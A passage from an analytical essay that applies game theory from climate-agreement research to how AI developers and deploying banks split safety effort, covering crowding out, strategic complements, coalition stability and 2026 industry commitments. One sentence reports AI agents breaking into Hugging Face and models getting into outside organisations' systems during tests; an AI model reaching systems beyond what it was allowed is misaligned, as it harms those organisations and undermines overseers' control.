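Suppose the developer cannot check how each bank supervises its assistant, and the law moves half of each bank's losses to the developer. A bank then loses only 50/F to errors, so it aims for a safety level of about 7.1 instead of 10. The developer still does 6.25 units, because more work would only lead the banks to do less. Final safety therefore falls to about 7.1, although total liability for any given error is unchanged. This problem is more likely when a bank keeps its customers' conversations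 away from the developer, as Starling does, because the bank's supervision is then harder for the developer to check.

Tsoy excludes catastrophic risk. Bargaining over fees would do little to reduce that risk, because a bank has little reason to pay extra to make a worldwide disaster less likely. The bank's own safeguards also cannot substitute for the developer's against such a disaster. The complete crowding out in the ten-bank example therefore applies to errors in the banks' services, but not to an accident in the developer's laboratory.

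### Several developers

Another of Tsoy's appendices adds competing developers. Each deployer first chooses a developer, and changing later is costly. A rival's offer gives the deployer a better alternative if negotiations fail, so it pays a lower fee. But the discount is the same however much safety work the developer has done, so an extra unit of work adds as much to the developer's income as it would without competition. Tsoy concludes that the main results should not depend much on the number of developers. Without switching costs, however, competing developers would cut their prices until they earned nothing from serving deployers, and would leave the market.

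The conclusion assumes that a developer's number of customers is fixed, but more developers may mean fewer customers for each. If two developers divide the ten banks equally, each collects from only five, and the same formula gives u = 1.6 instead of 6.25. Each bank then adds 8.75 instead of 7.5. Final safety is still 10, but the total cost rises from 80.25 to about 88.6 because the developers duplicate each other's work and leave more for the banks to duplicate.

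A developer with many customers also has some protection against newcomers. If a newcomer offered one bank an equally safe model, that bank alone would have to cover the newcomer's whole training cost of 5.25, while the established developer spreads the cost over ten banks. With a capture share of 0.5, the established developer can therefore charge each bank half of 5.25, which leaves it 21 after paying for training but would leave it nothing if it had only two banks.

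Deployers can also switch to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. If the ten banks use one that has only the basic unit of safety, each must add 9 units itself. Final safety remains 10, but the total cost rises to 90. In the market with 320 banks, where the developer had done all the safety work, the same switch would halve final safety from 20 to 10.

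## When one developer's safety effort raises or lowers another's

A developer's safety work can change other developers' choices even if they don't compete for customers. This could not happen in the original five-developer game, where every unit of safety was worth 6. But real safety work usually has diminishing returns, as when several developers publish research into the same hazard.

Suppose that when total safety is S, a further unit is worth 16 − 10S to each developer instead of 6, and costs stay the same. At S = 1 the unit is still worth 6, so all five developers still invest 0.2. If a new law makes one of them invest 0.3, the other four each cut back to about 0.186. Total safety then rises by about 0.043 instead of 0.1, because the cuts offset more than half of the increase.

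If only one of the other developers could adjust, it would cut its investment by 0.025, a quarter of the increase, so its response has a slope of −0.25. Efforts are strategic substitutes when this slope is negative and complements when it is positive.

### Adding the deployers' safeguards

Deployers' own safeguards can change this slope and even its sign. Let B(S, x) be a bank's benefit when total upstream safety is S and the bank's own safeguards are x, and let K(x) be the cost of those safeguards. Subscripts stand for derivatives. B_S is the value of a little more upstream safety. B_SS is how that value changes as S grows, and is negative with diminishing returns. B_Sx is how that value changes as the bank adds safeguards.

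The bank chooses x after the developers have chosen S. It adds safeguards until the next one costs as much as it gains, which means B_x = K'. If S then changes slightly, the bank changes x to keep the two sides equal:

dx/dS = B_Sx / (K'' − B_xx)

The denominator is positive as long as further safeguards become more expensive, less useful, or both.

Let V(S) be the bank's gain after it has chosen the best x and paid for it. At the best x, a small change in safeguards adds as much cost as benefit, so V' is simply B_S. Differentiating again, and letting x adjust, gives the curvature of V:

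V'' = B_SS + B_Sx × dx/dS = B_SS + (B_Sx)² / (K'' − B_xx)

Extra upstream safety changes the value of the next unit in two ways. It leaves less for that unit to do, and it leads the bank to change its own safeguards, which also affects the unit's value.

A developer that receives a share φ of the bank's gain through its prices, and has safety costs C(s), invests until φV' = C'. When the other developers add a little safety, it adjusts its own effort to restore this balance. If the others add dS and the developer responds with ds, then φV''(ds + dS) = C'' ds, and so:

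slope of response = ds/dS = φV'' / (C'' − φV'')

The numerator, φV'', is the change in the developer's reward for a further unit of effort. The denominator, C'' − φV'', is the rate at which its marginal cost rises, minus that same change, because the developer's own effort also affects the reward. The denominator must be positive for the developer to have a best choice, so the slope has the same sign as V''. In the example without safeguards, φV'' is −10 and C'' is 30, so the slope is −10/(30 + 10) = −0.25.

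*Climate agreements in a mitigation-adaptation game* (Bayramoglu, Finus and Jacques, 2018) derived this condition for countries. In that paper, S is the world's total cut in emissions and x is a country's protection against the effects of climate change, such as dykes. Ebert and Welsch had already shown in a two-country model that such protection could make the slope positive. *The efficacy of international environmental agreements when adaptation matters* (Finus, Furini and Rohrer, 2021) calls B_SS the direct effect and the added term the indirect effect. Efforts become complements when the indirect effect is larger.

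### Why the added term is positive

A bank's safeguards may replace upstream safety, which makes B_Sx negative, or support it, which makes B_Sx positive. The added term is positive in both cases because the formula squares B_Sx.

A bank can use a filter to replace some of the model's own resistance to fraud. Suppose hidden instructions would cost the bank £100,000 a year without any protection. The model stops a share S of them, and the filter stops a share x of the rest at a cost of £100,000 × x². If the model stops none, the bank's best filter stops half, and a one-percentage-point improvement in the model saves the bank £500. If the model stops half, the best filter stops only a quarter of the rest, and a further one-point improvement saves £750. The saving is larger because the bank relaxes its filter as the model improves, so an instruction the model misses is more likely to get through.

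Some monitoring works better when a model reliably reports where its instructions came from. As the reports improve, the bank gains more from monitoring and spends more on it, which makes further improvement in the reports more valuable. The next unit of upstream safety therefore gains value in this case too, although the bank has increased its safeguards instead of reducing them.

The added term does not always outweigh diminishing returns. In Tsoy's model, each unit of useful upstream work saves a bank that is still training the price of one unit of its own, whether that is the first unit or the tenth. The two terms cancel, and V'' is zero if we measure upstream work by its usefulness to the bank. If the bank's own training became more expensive as it did more, V'' would be negative. Safeguards that simply add to the developer's work can therefore weaken substitution but not reverse it.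 The filter can reverse it because the two layers multiply, since each stops a share of what the other would let through. (Mathematically, V'' can be positive only where B − K is not jointly concave, and diminishing returns to S and x separately do not guarantee joint concavity.)

The added term is small when K'' is large. Each extra safeguard then costs much more than the last, so the bank hardly changes its safeguards when S changes. *Accounting for adaptation and its effectiveness in International Environmental Agreements* (Furini and Bosello, 2020) gives a numerical example. A country's response to other countries' emissions cuts has a slope of −0.500 without adaptation and −0.444 with it. When the cost of adaptation rises ten times as steeply, the slope is −0.495, close to its value without adaptation.

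### A positive slope can come with less safety

The slope describes how a developer changes its effort when others change theirs, not how much effort it makes. Cheap safeguards can make the slope positive while reducing the effort every developer makes on its own.

Suppose each of the five developers supplies one bank, with a capture share of 0.5 and safety costs of 15s² as before. Each bank's benefit is 32S − 10S² + x(31 − 30S). Without safeguards, half the value of another unit is 16 − 10S, as in the opening example. The table shows what happens with safeguards, depending on how steeply their cost rises. All the numbers are invented.

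| How steeply the cost of safeguards rises, K'' | V'' | Slope of response | Investment per developer | Total safety, S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguards available | −20 | −0.25 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| 90 | −10 | −0.14 | 0.197 | 0.98 |
| 45 | 0 | 0 | 0.189 | 0.94 |
| 30 | 10 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.50 |

In the last row, efforts are complements, but each developer invests half as much as it would if the banks had no safeguards. If a law makes one developer raise its investment from 0.1 to 0.2, the other four each raise theirs from 0.1 to 0.15. Total safety rises by 0.3 to 0.8, which is still less than the developers would provide without the law if the banks had no safeguards.

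The cheap safeguards also leave everyone worse off in this example. A bank and its developer together receive 21.4 after costs without safeguards, and 17.6 with the cheap safeguards in the last row. Each bank still gains from its safeguards once the developers have chosen their investments, so it has no reason to give them up.

That loss does not always occur. The working-paper version of *Climate Agreements in a Mitigation-Adaptation Game* (Bayramoglu, Finus and Jacques, 2016) proves that adaptation lowers emission cuts whenever the two replace each other, however many countries cooperate. But total payoffs in its simulations were always higher with adaptation. In one set of 2,616 simulations, with three of ten countries cooperating, adaptation made efforts complementary, while average total cuts were 0.37 with adaptation and 1.25 without it. The countries did better because protecting themselves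 was worth more than the emission cuts they gave up.

When the two kinds of effort support each other, the level rises instead. In Furini and Bosello's example, the slope is −0.444 whether adaptation replaces emission cuts or supports them, because it depends on the interaction only through its square. Total cuts are 9.88 when adaptation replaces them and 14.81 when it supports them, compared with 9.90 without adaptation. A regulator who knew only the slope could not tell whether deployers' safeguards had raised or lowered upstream safety.

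There is also a limit to how strongly developers can respond in total. In the last row of the table, when one developer increases its effort, each of four others increases its own by a fifth as much, so their first-round responses add up to 0.8 of the original increase. If they added up to 1 or more, each round of increases would set off another at least as large, and the calculation would have no stable solution. Bayramoglu and colleagues assume this doesn't happen.

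### Moving first

The sign of the slope also determines what a developer gains by committing before its rivals choose. In the opening example, where efforts are substitutes, a developer that moves first does best by investing 0.09 instead of 0.2, because it knows the other four will make up part of the difference. They invest about 0.215 each, and total safety falls from 1 to 0.95.

In the last row of the table, the first mover does best by investing about 0.28 instead of 0.1. The other developers then raise their investment to 0.19, and total safety doubles to 1.03. The first mover stops there because the banks have by then dropped all their safeguards. Developers' efforts therefore become substitutes again, and the others would respond to any further increase by investing less.

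Finus and colleagues prove the corresponding result for a group of countries that chooses its emission cuts before the rest. If efforts are substitutes, the leaders do less than they would if everyone chose at once, and the followers lose. If efforts are complements, everyone does more and everyone gains, though the followers gain more than the leaders because they bear less of the cost. The same is true of the developers here. The leader's payoff rises from about 8.7 to 10.0 and each follower's rises to 10.7, so each developer would prefer that another went first.

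### From countries to companies

In the climate model, a country both cuts emissions and builds its own sea walls, so it counts all of V when it decides how much to cut. An AI developer does not install a bank's safeguards, and it counts V only to the extent that it shares in the bank's net gain. If the developer's capture share were 0.25 instead of 0.5, the slope in the last row of the table would fall from 0.20 to 0.09. If the share were zero, the slope would be zero whatever the banks did.

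Whether the formula applies also depends on the contract. In the model by Laufer and colleagues, the developer receives part of the deployer's revenue but bears none of its safety costs, so it does not maximize a share of V and the formula does not apply. The formula also fails for a developer that charges a flat fee and pays for the remaining harm, because banks can relax their safeguards and cancel the developer's gain from anyone's upstream effort.

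Each bank must also benefit from total safety, S, whichever model it rents. This is plausible for published research that every developer uses, but not for safety training that improves only one company's model. Yet if every model contains the same published improvement, a bank has little reason to pay its own supplier for it. The developer can still capture part of the gain if switching to a rival would be expensive for the bank, as Tsoy assumes when he extends his model to several developers. Otherwise, the developer captures little of the value of the work it publishes, even though every bank can benefit from it.

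These requirements make the climate result less likely to hold for AI. The result is most plausible where developers share methods against a common threat such as fraud, banks are tied to their suppliers, and the banks' safeguards are cheap to expand or reduce. It is of little relevance to catastrophic accidents, because banks have few safeguards against them to adjust.

### Complements without adaptation

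Developers' efforts can also be complements for reasons unrelated to deployers' safeguards. In the weakest-link case, a developer raises its effort when the rival making the least effort does, up to the level it would choose alone. The effect is weaker when any of three developers could independently cause a catastrophe. If two of them each have an 80% chance of avoiding one, raising the third's chance by one percentage point raises the chance that all three avoid one by 0.64 points. If the first two each have a 90% chance, the same improvement by the third adds 0.81 points.

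Conditional promises can make efforts complementary even in the original game, where a unit of safety is always worth 6. Suppose all five developers promise to invest 1 as long as the others do, and to go back to 0.2 for good if anyone cuts back. A developer that breaks the promise gains 9.6 per period until the others notice, and afterwards receives 5.4 per period instead of 15, a loss of 9.6. If the others notice after one period, a developer will keep the promise as long as it values £1 in the next period at 50p or more today. If they need two periods, the threshold rises to about 71p. Outside inspectors could therefore help sustain such promises by making cheating visible sooner.

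Customers who compare suppliers may have a similar effect, but comparison alone is not enough to produce it. If a developer gains a fixed amount of sales for every unit of safety, it invests more, but its choice still does not depend on what its rivals do. Tsoy's deployers behave in much the same way. Competition raises their safety investment, but in his approximation none of them responds to another's investment.

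Efforts become complements if customers punish a developer more heavily the further it falls behind. Suppose that, in the original game, a developer below its rivals' average loses sales worth 15 times the square of the gap. If the rivals invest 0.4 on average, it raises its own investment from 0.2 to 0.3. But if all five start at 0.2, nobody is behind, and they all stay there. The penalty would therefore spread an improvement only after some developer had made it for another reason. The penalty also works only for safety that customers can see and care about.

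### Anthropic's pause and OpenAI's evaluators

Two decisions in 2026 look like responses to rivals, one towards less caution and the other towards more. In February, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. The company would no longer pause without a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

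A weakest link could explain the change, since a pause by one developer protects people less if a rival continues without safeguards. Racing explains it equally well, because Anthropic loses more sales by pausing when a rival is close behind, even if the rival's safety work has no effect on the value of Anthropic's own. The condition differs from a promise to pause if the others do, because it concerns Anthropic's lead, which depends on how capable its rivals' models are and not on how careful the rivals are. If customers would have rewarded Anthropic for keeping the old pledge, the reward was evidently too small to prevent the change.

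In September, Anthropic pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access comparable to an employee's. On 12 September, Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. This looks like a clear case of complements, with one company raising its effort and its closest rival immediately matching it. OpenAI may have feared looking less careful than Anthropic to customers, staff or politicians. A conditional promise does not explain the match, because Anthropic had not made its pledge conditional on OpenAI's.

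OpenAI's next step was more modest. On 16 November it signed agreements with four organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that their access falls well short of the promise. Apollo's team of six will stay for four months, and Transluce's first assessment lasts six weeks. The evaluators cannot read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and the company limits whom they may talk to. None of the four assessments covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed also regard the arrangement as a retreat from Altman's pledge.

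This gap would make sense if OpenAI mainly wanted to avoid falling visibly behind, because outsiders can compare announcements more easily than access. But OpenAI may also be treating the short assessments as a trial before wider access. Anthropic's arrangement has also drawn criticism. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic's first embedded evaluator is Accenture, with which it already runs a joint business group, while a group of evaluators argued in an open letter that evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the companies they assess.

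Neither episode shows the slope, because several things changed for both companies at about the same time. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July, and Anthropic had disclosed that its models had got into outside organisations' systems during tests. The White House accord of 29 September included a commitment to external auditors, and the Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into the industry. *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a CNBC report reposted by Formosa Deportiva, says that President Trump and most of the largest US technology companies supported embedded evaluators. When OpenAI announced its agreements in November, it presented them as fulfilling the accord and did not mention Altman's pledge. OpenAI had also used outside assessors before either company made a promise, as its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external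 testing* (2025) describes.

A shared shock can make developers change their investment in the same direction, whether the slope is positive or negative. In the opening example, where the slope is −0.25, suppose an accident raises the value of every unit of safety by 8, to 24 − 10S. All five developers then raise their investment from 0.2 to 0.3. Each would still invest less if the others invested more, but an observer who saw one developer announce its increase a few days before the others might conclude that they had followed it.

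Announcements are also a poor measure of effort. The policy that dropped Anthropic's pause pledge also introduced safety roadmaps and risk reports, so the change alone does not show whether the company's total safety effort went up or down. OpenAI could pay for evaluators by spending less on safety work that outsiders cannot see.

Climate economists have the same difficulty, even though they have much more data. Finus and colleagues found no estimates of the slope of countries' responses to one another. Some studies find that countries' environmental standards rise together, but mainly because of political pressure from neighbours, the spread of technology, and trade. A better test for AI would need an event that changed one developer's safety costs without directly affecting its rivals, such as a subsidy that only one company could claim. It would also need comparable figures for the rivals'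 safety spending before and after.

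## Costly adaptation and the size of a stable safety coalition

So far, each developer has chosen its safety investment alone. Developers could instead form a coalition whose members choose their investments together to maximize their combined payoff, while everyone else keeps acting alone. If nobody can force a developer to join or stay, the coalition lasts only while each member does better by staying than by leaving. The number of developers it can hold depends partly on how much it costs banks to protect themselves.

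Economists developed this theory for climate agreements between countries. No published study appears to have applied it to AI developers, whose customers do the adapting, so conclusions about AI coalitions rest on analogy.

### Why three members

A coalition is stable if no member would gain by leaving (internal stability) and no outsider would gain by joining (external stability). Grabisch, Parilina and colleagues (2026), in *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation*, trace these conditions to a 1983 study of price-fixing cartels. Both conditions assume that only one company joins or leaves at a time, while the others stay in or out as before but may change how much they invest.

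In the original five-developer game, a unit of safety is worth 6 to each developer, and investing s costs a developer 15s². An outsider invests 0.2, as before. Each member of a coalition of p developers counts the benefit to all p members, so it invests 0.2p.

| Members | Total safety | Each member receives | Each outsider receives | A member that leaves receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | – | 5.4 | – |
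| 2 | 1.4 | 6.0 | 7.8 | 5.4 |
| 3 | 2.2 | 7.8 | 12.6 | 7.8 |
| 4 | 3.4 | 10.8 | 19.8 | 12.6 |
| 5 | 5.0 | 15.0 | – | 19.8 |

A member of a two-developer coalition would lose 0.6 by leaving. In a coalition of three, a member does equally well by staying or leaving, and economists assume that it stays. A member would gain 1.8 by leaving a coalition of four and 4.8 by leaving a coalition of five. The largest stable coalition therefore has three members.

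The result does not depend on these particular numbers. Let b be the value of a unit of safety to each developer and let cs²/2 be the cost of effort, so that here b = 6 and c = 30. A member of a coalition of p invests pb/c and an outsider invests b/c. If one member leaves, it cuts its own investment by (p − 1)b/c. Each of the p − 1 others also cuts by b/c, because it now has one fewer partner to consider. Total safety falls by 2(p − 1)b/c, which costs the leaver 2(p − 1)b²/c in benefits and saves it (p² − 1)b²/2c in effort. Subtracting the saving from the loss gives

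gain from staying = (b²/c) × (p − 1)(3 − p)/2

This is positive for two members, zero for three and negative for any more. b and c change only the size of the gain, and the number of developers does not affect it. A coalition of two is also stable, because a third developer gains nothing by joining, although all the other developers would be better off if it did.

Other assumptions about costs and benefits give stable coalitions of similar size. According to Grabisch and colleagues, the founding papers by Scott Barrett (1994) and by Carlo Carraro and Domenico Siniscalco (1993) typically found coalitions of two or three members, and a later paper found at most four members when costs and benefits are both quadratic.

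A coalition of three is small relative to the number of countries in the world, but not relative to the number of frontier AI developers. In the five-developer game, it achieves 45% of the gain from full cooperation. With 50 developers, it would achieve about 0.5%.

The result also depends on what members expect to happen after a departure. A member of the full coalition that looks further ahead than the two tests require would expect a second member to follow it out, because each of the remaining four would rather have 12.6 outside than 10.8 inside. The coalition would then settle at three, and the first developer to leave would end up with 12.6 instead of 19.8. This is less than the 15 it gets by staying, so it stays. If it expected the whole coalition to collapse, it would have even more reason to stay, since leaving would give it only 5.4. Grabisch and colleagues also find that charging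 a country for leaving can enlarge a stable agreement. Here, an exit charge above 4.8 would keep all five developers in the coalition.

### Cheaper safeguards for the banks

When banks can protect themselves, the value of upstream safety depends on how much they do. Suppose each of the five developers supplies one bank and receives all of that bank's net gain, so the capture share φ is 1. The bank's benefit is

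12S − S²/2 + 11x − 2Sx

and its safeguards cost κx²/2. The term −S²/2 gives upstream safety mildly diminishing returns, and −2Sx means that upstream safety and the bank's safeguards partly replace each other. The number κ (kappa) measures how steeply the cost of safeguards rises. Effort still costs a developer 15s². The formula has the same form as one in the climate literature, but the numbers are invented for illustration and do not come from any of the papers.

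As before, the developers choose first, and each bank then picks its best level of safeguards, x = (11 − 2S)/κ. The next unit of upstream safety is worth 12 − S − 2x to the bank and its developer. Substituting for x gives 9.25 − 0.5S when κ is 8, a constant 6.5 when κ is 4, and 1 + S when κ is 2. The table's gains are averages over all five developers, compared with having no coalition.

| Cost of safeguards, κ | Stable members | Safety with no coalition | Safety with the stable coalition | Gain from the stable coalition | Gain if all five cooperated |
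|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguards available | 2 | 1.71 | 2.27 | 3.9 | 15.4 |
| 8 | 2 | 1.42 | 1.93 | 3.0 | 13.7 |
| 4 | 3 | 1.08 | 2.38 | 5.1 | 11.3 |
| 2 | 5 | 0.20 | 5.00 | 2.3 | 2.3 |

Without a coalition, total safety again falls as safeguards become cheaper. At κ = 2, the first unit of upstream safety is worth 1 to each developer, compared with 12 if the banks had no safeguards.

The size of a stable coalition depends on how the value of an extra unit of safety changes when a member leaves. At κ = 8, each extra unit is worth less as total safety grows. If one of three members leaves, total safety falls from 2.87 to 1.93, and an extra unit becomes more valuable to everyone else. The remaining members therefore cut their investment by less than they otherwise would, and the outsiders invest slightly more. The member who leaves loses 7.5 in benefits but saves 8.0 in effort, so a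 coalition of three is not stable.

At κ = 4, the banks' response exactly cancels the diminishing returns. Each unit of safety is then worth 6.5 regardless of the total, so the game reduces to the classic one, in which the stable coalition has three members.

At κ = 2, each unit of safety is worth more when there is more of it, because the banks drop safeguards and rely more on the model. When all five developers cooperate, each invests 1 and a unit of safety is worth 6. If one leaves, a unit is worth less, so the others cut back, which lowers its value again. The remaining four end up investing 0.31 each, and total safety falls from 5 to 1.31. The developer that left saves 14.9 in effort but loses 15.3 in benefits, so it would have been better off staying.

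The full coalition is stable only when κ is between about 1.83 and 2.09. At κ = 2.1, one member leaves and the other four stay, and total safety is about 1.8. Below 1.83, the banks protect themselves so thoroughly that a developer acting alone has no reason to provide even the first unit of safety. Because the stable range is so narrow, a regulator is unlikely to make safeguards cheap enough to hold the coalition together without making them so cheap that the coalition has nothing to do.

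The share of the banks' net gain that developers capture matters just as much. If it falls from 1 to 0.5, with κ still at 2, a unit of safety is worth half as much to developers. The stable coalition shrinks from five members to three, and total safety falls from 5 to 0.22. Even full cooperation would produce only 0.71. Each increase in safety raises the value of the next unit, which multiplies the coalition's initial effort by six when the share is 1. When the share is 0.5, the initial effort is half as large and is multiplied by only 1.7. A member that leaves the full coalition then loses 0.25 in benefits but saves 0.30 in effort, so it leaves.

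At κ = 2, developers would have to capture about 91% of the banks' gains for all five to stay in the coalition. Companies that publish their safety research would find this hard, because they capture little of its value.

### Barrett's paradox

Barrett found in 1994 that stable coalitions are either small or have little to gain from cooperating. Economists call this the paradox of cooperation, and it appears in the example. At κ = 2, the full coalition gives developers an average gain of 2.3, while a coalition of two achieves 3.9 when the banks have no safeguards. Full cooperation gives each developer a payoff of about 32.7 in every row of the table, but the payoff without a coalition rises from 17.3 to 30.4 as safeguards become cheaper. All the developers stay in the coalition only when the banks could do nearly as well without it.

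Finus and colleagues looked for the paradox in simulations with 100 countries. When cuts were strategic complements and adaptation replaced them, all 100 countries sometimes formed a stable coalition, but full cooperation then raised total welfare by no more than about 0.01%. In their base case, full cooperation would have raised welfare by 176%, but the stable coalition had three members and raised it by 0.21%.

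They found one exception. If adaptation makes emission cuts more valuable instead of replacing them, a large coalition can also achieve a great deal. Changing −2Sx to +2Sx in the bank's benefit, with κ at 2, shows the difference. The stable coalition still has five members, but cooperation raises each developer's payoff from 134 to 1,353. (The numbers are extreme because nothing in the formula limits how valuable safety can become.)

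Finus and colleagues give the exception little weight because they found only one study claiming such a relationship, on flood prevention along the Ganges and Brahmaputra. It may be more common in AI. For example, a bank's monitoring and a model's reports on the source of its instructions make each other more useful. But two other safeguards, filters and payment caps, mostly replace upstream safety.

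Another reason not to dismiss a large coalition whose members gain little is that the payoffs in the AI example include only developers and banks. In the climate models, by contrast, each country's payoff includes the harm to its own people. At κ = 2, the coalition raises total safety by 4.8 units and the five developers' combined payoff by 11.5. If each unit of safety also saved the public 10, the public would gain 48. The coalition could therefore be valuable to the public, provided that the upstream work also reduces harm to people who are not customers.

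### The White House accord

The White House accord of September 2026 has many members for such a small industry. Five of its six signatories train leading models, and the sixth, Nvidia, supplies most of the chips. The accord is voluntary and provides for audits, but it sets no limit on the speed of AI development.

The accord resembles Barrett's large coalition that achieves little, but probably for a different reason. His paradox concerns problems where even full cooperation would benefit the members little. That seems unlikely in an industry whose leaders say they need to slow down. In Gan's model of the race, a common speed limit cut the probability of catastrophe far more than extra safety work did. The accord looks more like a deliberately modest agreement, which attracts members by requiring less of them.

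Bayramoglu and colleagues cite earlier work by Barrett, and by Michael Finus and Stefan Maus, showing that agreements with lower targets can hold more members. Suppose that, in the original five-developer game, coalition members count only half of the benefit their work brings to one another. With all five inside, a unit of safety counts as 6 plus half of 24, or 18, and each developer invests 0.6 instead of 1. Total safety is 3 and each receives 12.6. If one leaves, the other four cut back to 0.5 each and the leaver still receives 12.6, so this modest coalition of five is just stable. It provides more safety than the ambitious coalition of three, under which the total is 2.2.

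Such an agreement must still require more than its members would do alone. If the five promised to invest 0.2 each, all of them would keep the promise and nothing would change. OpenAI, for example, used outside assessors before it signed the accord. Audits that companies would have arranged anyway add no safety, though an audit that finds a fault and delays a release could. It is too early to tell which kind of audit the accord will produce.

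Members also seem to stay in the accord for a different reason than in the models, where a member stays because the others would do less if it left. If Meta left the accord, the other five companies would probably keep their auditors. But any company that left would risk displeasing a government that buys its products and can regulate them. That risk acts as a penalty for leaving, and it may be enough to hold companies to promises that demand little of them. The penalty would have to be much larger to hold them to a limit on development speed, and it does nothing to bring in developers outside the United States.

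### Why the climate papers disagree

Bayramoglu and colleagues reported the most hopeful result. In the two examples they analyzed, coalitions had at least three members whenever adaptation made countries' cuts strategic complements, and sometimes included every country. But with ten countries, the full coalition was stable in only 4 of 2,620 simulations in one set and 6 of 3,967 in another, about 0.15% of each. In all the others, the stable coalition had three members. In the four cases from the first set, the full coalition raised the countries' total payoff by about 1.4%, whereas agreements between three countries without adaptation had raised it by 50%.

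Adaptation can also shrink a coalition. In another of their sets of cases, it made countries' responses to one another slightly less negative, but still negative. No coalition formed in 1,596 of 1,701 cases, although two countries would have cooperated in every one of them without adaptation. A weaker tendency to offset each other's efforts therefore does not by itself make cooperation easier.

Much of the disagreement between papers comes from how they model adaptation's effect on harm. Rubio (2018), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, compares two versions of a model in which countries' emissions are strategic complements. In one, adaptation reduces the harm from each further unit of pollution by a proportion, and larger potential gains from cooperation lead to larger coalitions, contrary to Barrett's paradox. In the other, adaptation subtracts an amount from that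 harm, and the only stable coalition has three members, however large the potential gains. Strategic complementarity therefore does not guarantee a large coalition.

Subtraction is even less favourable in *The Impact of Adaptation on the Stability of International Environmental Agreements* (2019), which revises Breton and Sbragia's 2017 working paper of the same title. The harm to a country is ω(E − a)²/2, where E is total pollution, a is the country's adaptation and ω is its sensitivity to pollution. Adaptation costs ηa²/2. In the slope condition for strategic complements, the direct effect is −ω and the added term is ω²/(ω + η), so their sum is −ωη/(ω + η), which is negative however cheap adaptation becomes. Cuts are therefore always substitutes when countries choose adaptation at the same time as their cuts or afterwards, and no stable agreement on cuts has more than two members.

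A bank's filter is a proportional adaptation because it stops a share of whatever the model lets through. A payment cap that reduces the loss from each error is also proportional. A bank's own training, as Tsoy models it, adds to the developer's work and is closer to subtractive adaptation. The more hopeful climate results are therefore more relevant to fraud than to ordinary mistakes in a bank's specialist tasks.

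The order of decisions matters too. In the 2017 and 2019 papers, countries build their defences before they decide how much to emit. A country with strong defences will later cut its emissions less, and the others, knowing this, will cut more. Each country therefore has a reason to build too much. An agreement to build less can attract many members, even if each member still chooses its own emissions.

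In Breton and Sbragia's figures for 50 countries, 44 join an agreement on adaptation alone when pollution is very harmful and adaptation is very cheap. Total costs fall to 27.5% of what they would be without the agreement. If the agreement also covers emissions, 41 join, but it does not survive, because a country can leave and emit more once the defences are in place. The 2019 version proves that at most two countries would go on cutting emissions together.

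These large coalitions depend on extremely effective adaptation. In the 44-member case, a country that chose its defences after emissions were known would remove about 99% of its exposure to pollution. Borrero and Rubio (2021), in *An Adaptation-Mitigation Game*, also let countries adapt first, but limit how much adaptation can achieve. Full cooperation is then stable only if adaptation is extremely effective. Otherwise, an agreement on both adaptation and emissions has three members, and an agreement on adaptation alone has at most six. Borrero and Rubio conclude that, at reasonable levels of effectiveness, adaptation does not promote participation.

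This mechanism carries over poorly to AI, because a bank that buys filters early has no upstream safety work to shift to others, as a country that builds sea walls early shifts some of its emission cuts to other countries. The nearest case is a company such as Google, which both trains models and runs its own services on them. A bank regulator would also have little reason to permit an agreement to build fewer safeguards, since it wants banks to be able to cope when a model fails.

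Letting a coalition move first can make it larger without achieving much more. When countries' cuts are substitutes, Finus and colleagues prove that a coalition that moves first is at least as large as one that moves at the same time as everyone else. Joining is more attractive because members can leave some of the cuts to the followers. In one simulation, 81 of 100 countries joined, but even full cooperation would have raised welfare by almost nothing. In another, full cooperation would have raised welfare by 136%, but a coalition that moved first had only three members and achieved a gain of 1.9%. With simultaneous moves, the coalition had two members and achieved 0.8%. When cuts are complements, moving first can shrink the stable coalition from all 100 countries to three.

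Most of these models also assume identical countries. Lazkano, Marrouch and Nkuiya (2016), in *Adaptation to climate change*, divide them into one group with cheap adaptation and another with expensive adaptation. When harm rises in proportion to pollution, the coalition still has the usual three members, according to Breton and Sbragia. When harm rises faster than that, Lazkano and colleagues report numerical examples with large coalitions, but say that small changes in the parameter values can make these coalitions disappear.

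One of their supporting results seems to have the wrong sign. They conclude that when harm is proportional to pollution, a country always emits more if others emit less. Their formula for the country's response is 1/(βc − 1), where β measures how quickly the benefit of emitting declines and c how steeply the cost of adaptation rises. The response is negative only if βc is below 1, but then their solution is not a maximum, because a country would do better by raising its emissions and its adaptation together. If βc is above 1, the response is positive, so a country emits less when others emit less and countries' efforts are complements, as Rubio also finds.

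Differences between developers could make side payments necessary. In the earlier example, a unit of safety was worth 18 to the one large developer and 3 to each of the four small ones. If the large developer formed a coalition with one small developer, each would invest 0.7. The large developer would gain 10.65, but the small one would lose 5.1, because it would pay for work that mostly benefits its partner. It would join only if the large developer paid it more than 5.1, for example by providing computing power for safety tests. Both would then be better off, and total safety would rise from 1 to 1.7.

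| Source | Main assumption | Stable coalition |
|---|---|---|
| Bayramoglu and colleagues | Adaptation chosen with or after emission cuts | At least three if cuts are complements; very rarely everyone |
| Rubio | Adaptation reduces harm by a proportion, or by an amount | Grows with the potential gains, or always three |
| Breton and Sbragia | Adaptation chosen first | Up to all countries, if they coordinate adaptation |
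| Borrero and Rubio | Adaptation chosen first, with limited effect | Three, or up to six for adaptation alone, unless adaptation is extremely effective |
| Lazkano and colleagues | Unequal adaptation costs | Sometimes large, but sensitive to the numbers |
| Finus and colleagues | Coalition may move first | Larger if cuts are substitutes, but with little to gain |

None of these papers has a counterpart to the capture share, which mattered so much in the five-developer example. An AI version of the theory would therefore have to start from the contracts between developers and deployers, which the climate models did not need.

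## Partial excludability and safety clubs

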